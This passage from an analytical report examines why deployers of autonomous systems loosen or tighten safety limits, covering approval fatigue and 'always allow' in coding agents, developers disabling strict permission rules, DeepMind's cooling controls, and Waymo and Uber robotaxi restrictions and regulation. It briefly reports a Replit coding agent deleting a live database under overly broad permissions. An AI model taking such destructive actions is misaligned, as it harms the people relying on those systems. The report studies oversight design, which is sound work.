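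Approval prompts take up the user's attention. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of them, according to Wang and colleagues. They compare this with research on web browsers, in which users clicked through more than 90% of certain security warnings without reading them. Many agents offer an "always allow" option to reduce the number of prompts. Each use widens the agent's permissions, and none of the systems has a principled way to narrow them again.

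The decision can be reasonable for the person who makes it. Suppose a prompt takes 10 seconds to read, and one in 5,000 reveals an action that would do real damage. If the user would need an hour to repair the damage, reading each prompt saves 0.7 seconds on average and isn't worth the time. If the user's company would lose 1,000 hours, reading each prompt saves 12 minutes on average, but most of that benefit goes to other people.

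Wang and colleagues also describe a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. They attribute it to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. The incident shows the danger of broad permissions, but not why they were set so broadly. Their argument that fatigue leads to wider permissions is plausible and fits the browser research, but they don't measure this effect or count how often users choose "always allow".

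The most direct remark about formal rules comes from Mondl and colleagues, who translated written policies into a formal permissions language. They noticed that people who write rules for high-stakes work tend to make them too strict. In field testing, they found that when the rules were too narrow, the agent became so much less useful that developers turned the protections off. They mention this only in passing and don't say how many developers did it, how much the rules had reduced performance or what happened afterwards. They also work for a company that develops software for enforcing such rules, and they use the remark to argue for part of their own method.

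If the pattern is common, a stricter rule can give less protection overall. Suppose a strict rule prevents 99% of harmful actions, but 30% of developers switch it off. It then prevents about 69% of harmful actions across all developers. If a looser rule prevents 90% and only 2% of developers switch it off, it prevents about 88% overall.

### Limits that deployers kept or tightened

When DeepMind's AI took direct control of cooling in several Google data centres, the company deliberately kept it from the start within a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that this meant giving up some energy savings. The system discarded any action it had low confidence in. It then checked its chosen actions against the operators' safety limits, and a local controller at the data centre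 checked them again.

The system still reduced the energy needed for cooling by about 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data rather than wider limits. They don't say how much more energy the system could have saved without the restrictions. They planned to widen the limits as the technology matured.

DeepMind's position made caution easier. The system was already saving a lot of energy within its narrow limits, so the restriction reduced the savings without threatening the project. A cooling failure would also have damaged Google's own services, so h in the earlier formula was high: the company that got the savings would also have borne most of the harm. The plan to widen the limits later shows that the lost savings mattered to DeepMind, but it made the change depend on experience.

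Waymo has also tightened its limits when it had no complete fix. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it restricted operation in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent solution, according to an NHTSA recall notice. The restriction presumably reduced its rides, and its freeway pause in May 2026 was a larger sacrifice of the same kind. Uber made similar sacrifices after the Tempe crash, when it gave up speed and paid for a second person in each car.

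All three restrictions followed a known hazard or an accident, whereas DeepMind set its narrow limits in advance. If most deployers tighten specifications only after something goes wrong, they will respond better to frequent small failures than to rare catastrophes.

### How regulators push back

Fines, bans and liability make the deployer bear more of the harm, which raises h. The officers who stopped the Waymo in San Bruno could not ticket it because California police had no power to cite a driverless car. Under the state's new rules, they can cite the company that owns the car. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A company whose cars do not comply may lose part or all of its permit.

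A recall deters a company like Waymo less than it deters an ordinary carmaker, because Waymo owns its cars and can update their software itself. It finished installing the school-bus fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, two weeks before it decided to issue the recall. The recall created a public record and may have hurt the company's reputation, but it required almost no further work on the cars.

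Bans do deployers much more harm. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department cited the Burlingame incident and another in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were forming a blockade. In June, Waymo had decided for itself when its cars were ready to return, but now it must provide enough evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations.

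Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but it also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Two of the five, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, are in California, and the order did not apply to the other three. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

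This pressure works best when the harm is easy to see and trace. A bystander can photograph a robotaxi in a construction zone, but would find it much harder to notice that a company had changed a braking assumption or that an employee had given a coding agent access to a live database.

### How well do the cases show that cost was the cause?

No case includes all four things needed to show convincingly that performance losses led a deployer to loosen a specification: a strict limit, a measured loss of performance, a later loosening of the limit, and a record linking the loss to the loosening.

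| Case | Evidence that performance cost caused the loosening | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's assertive driving | Strong | Unclear which limits changed |
| Uber's second operator | Fairly strong | The new tablet also made the change possible |
| Uber's one-second braking delay | Fairly strong | No record of an earlier, stricter version |
| Developers who disabled formal rules | Moderate | One remark, with no numbers |
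| "Always allow" in coding agents | Moderate | No count of how often users choose it |
| Volvo's braking disabled by Uber | Weak | The final report gives technical reasons |
| Waymo's return to freeways in June 2026 | Weak | No stated link to lost trips |
| Waymo and school buses | Very weak | Side effect of a software update |

These cases are also a skewed sample. The public learned about Uber's braking delay because a woman died and federal investigators examined the software. There is usually no report when a company loosens a limit and nothing goes wrong, or when a manager refuses to loosen one. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often performance costs lead to loosening, or how often loosening is a mistake.

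Companies' stated reasons also call for some caution. Uber gave its explanation to investigators after a death, although Volvo supported its account of the radar problem. Ludwick had less reason to invent a commercial motive, because wanting to expand is not the most flattering reason a robotaxi company could give for making its cars more assertive.
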